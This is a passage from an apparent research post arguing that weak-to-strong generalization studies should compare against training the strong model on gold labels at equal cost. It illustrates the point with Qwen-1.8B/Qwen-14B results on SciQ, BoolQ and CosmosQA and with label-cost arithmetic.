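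Some papers also have a good reason to leave out the baseline of ground-truth labels at equal cost. Most of these studies propose a new way of using weak labels and test whether it beats older ways. For that comparison, every method should get the same weak labels, and the cost of ground-truth labels is irrelevant. But readers may wrongly conclude that a method is worth using because it beats other weak-label methods.

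### One result at equal cost

The standard design already contains part of the missing comparison. The supervisor and the ceiling model each train on gold labels for a different half of the data. If the halves are similar, the ceiling model can stand in for a strong model trained on the supervisor's gold labels.

These are the best results in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which had Qwen-1.8B supervise Qwen-14B:

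| Task | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, science questions | 83.8% | 90.6% | 93.4% | 0.71 |
| BoolQ, reading comprehension | 78.9% | 83.4% | 89.9% | 0.41 |
| CosmosQA, common sense | 79.1% | 83.9% | 89.7% | 0.45 |

On SciQ, the best of the seven methods tested reached a PGR of 0.71. But a developer who had to buy the supervisor's gold labels would have done about 3 points better by training Qwen-14B on them directly, and would have saved the cost of the weak labels. On the other two tasks, direct training would have done about 6 points better.

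The same reading does not always favour gold labels. In Le and colleagues' experiments on preferences, students trained in the ordinary way scored above the ceiling in 5 of 12 settings, by 0.2 to 1.6 points. In those 5, buying gold labels for a small supervisor and using it to label the rest was at least as good as training the large model on the same number of gold labels. One likely reason is that human preference labels are noisy, and a supervisor's probabilities smooth out some of the noise. SciQ questions have definite answers, so their gold labels contain less noise to smooth out.

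If the supervisor stands for a non-expert who needs no gold labels, the ceiling is no longer the right comparison for SciQ. The student trained on at most 10,000 weak labels, which would cost $1,000 at $0.10 each. An equal-cost comparison then requires the accuracy of Qwen-14B with 1,000 gold labels, but the study measured accuracy only at the largest number of gold labels. Runs with 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 gold labels would show how accuracy changes with fewer. If the model reached 90.6% with 200 gold labels, 10,000 weak labels would be worth buying only when a gold label cost more than 50 times as much as a weak one. If it needed 2,000, a price ratio of 5 would be enough.
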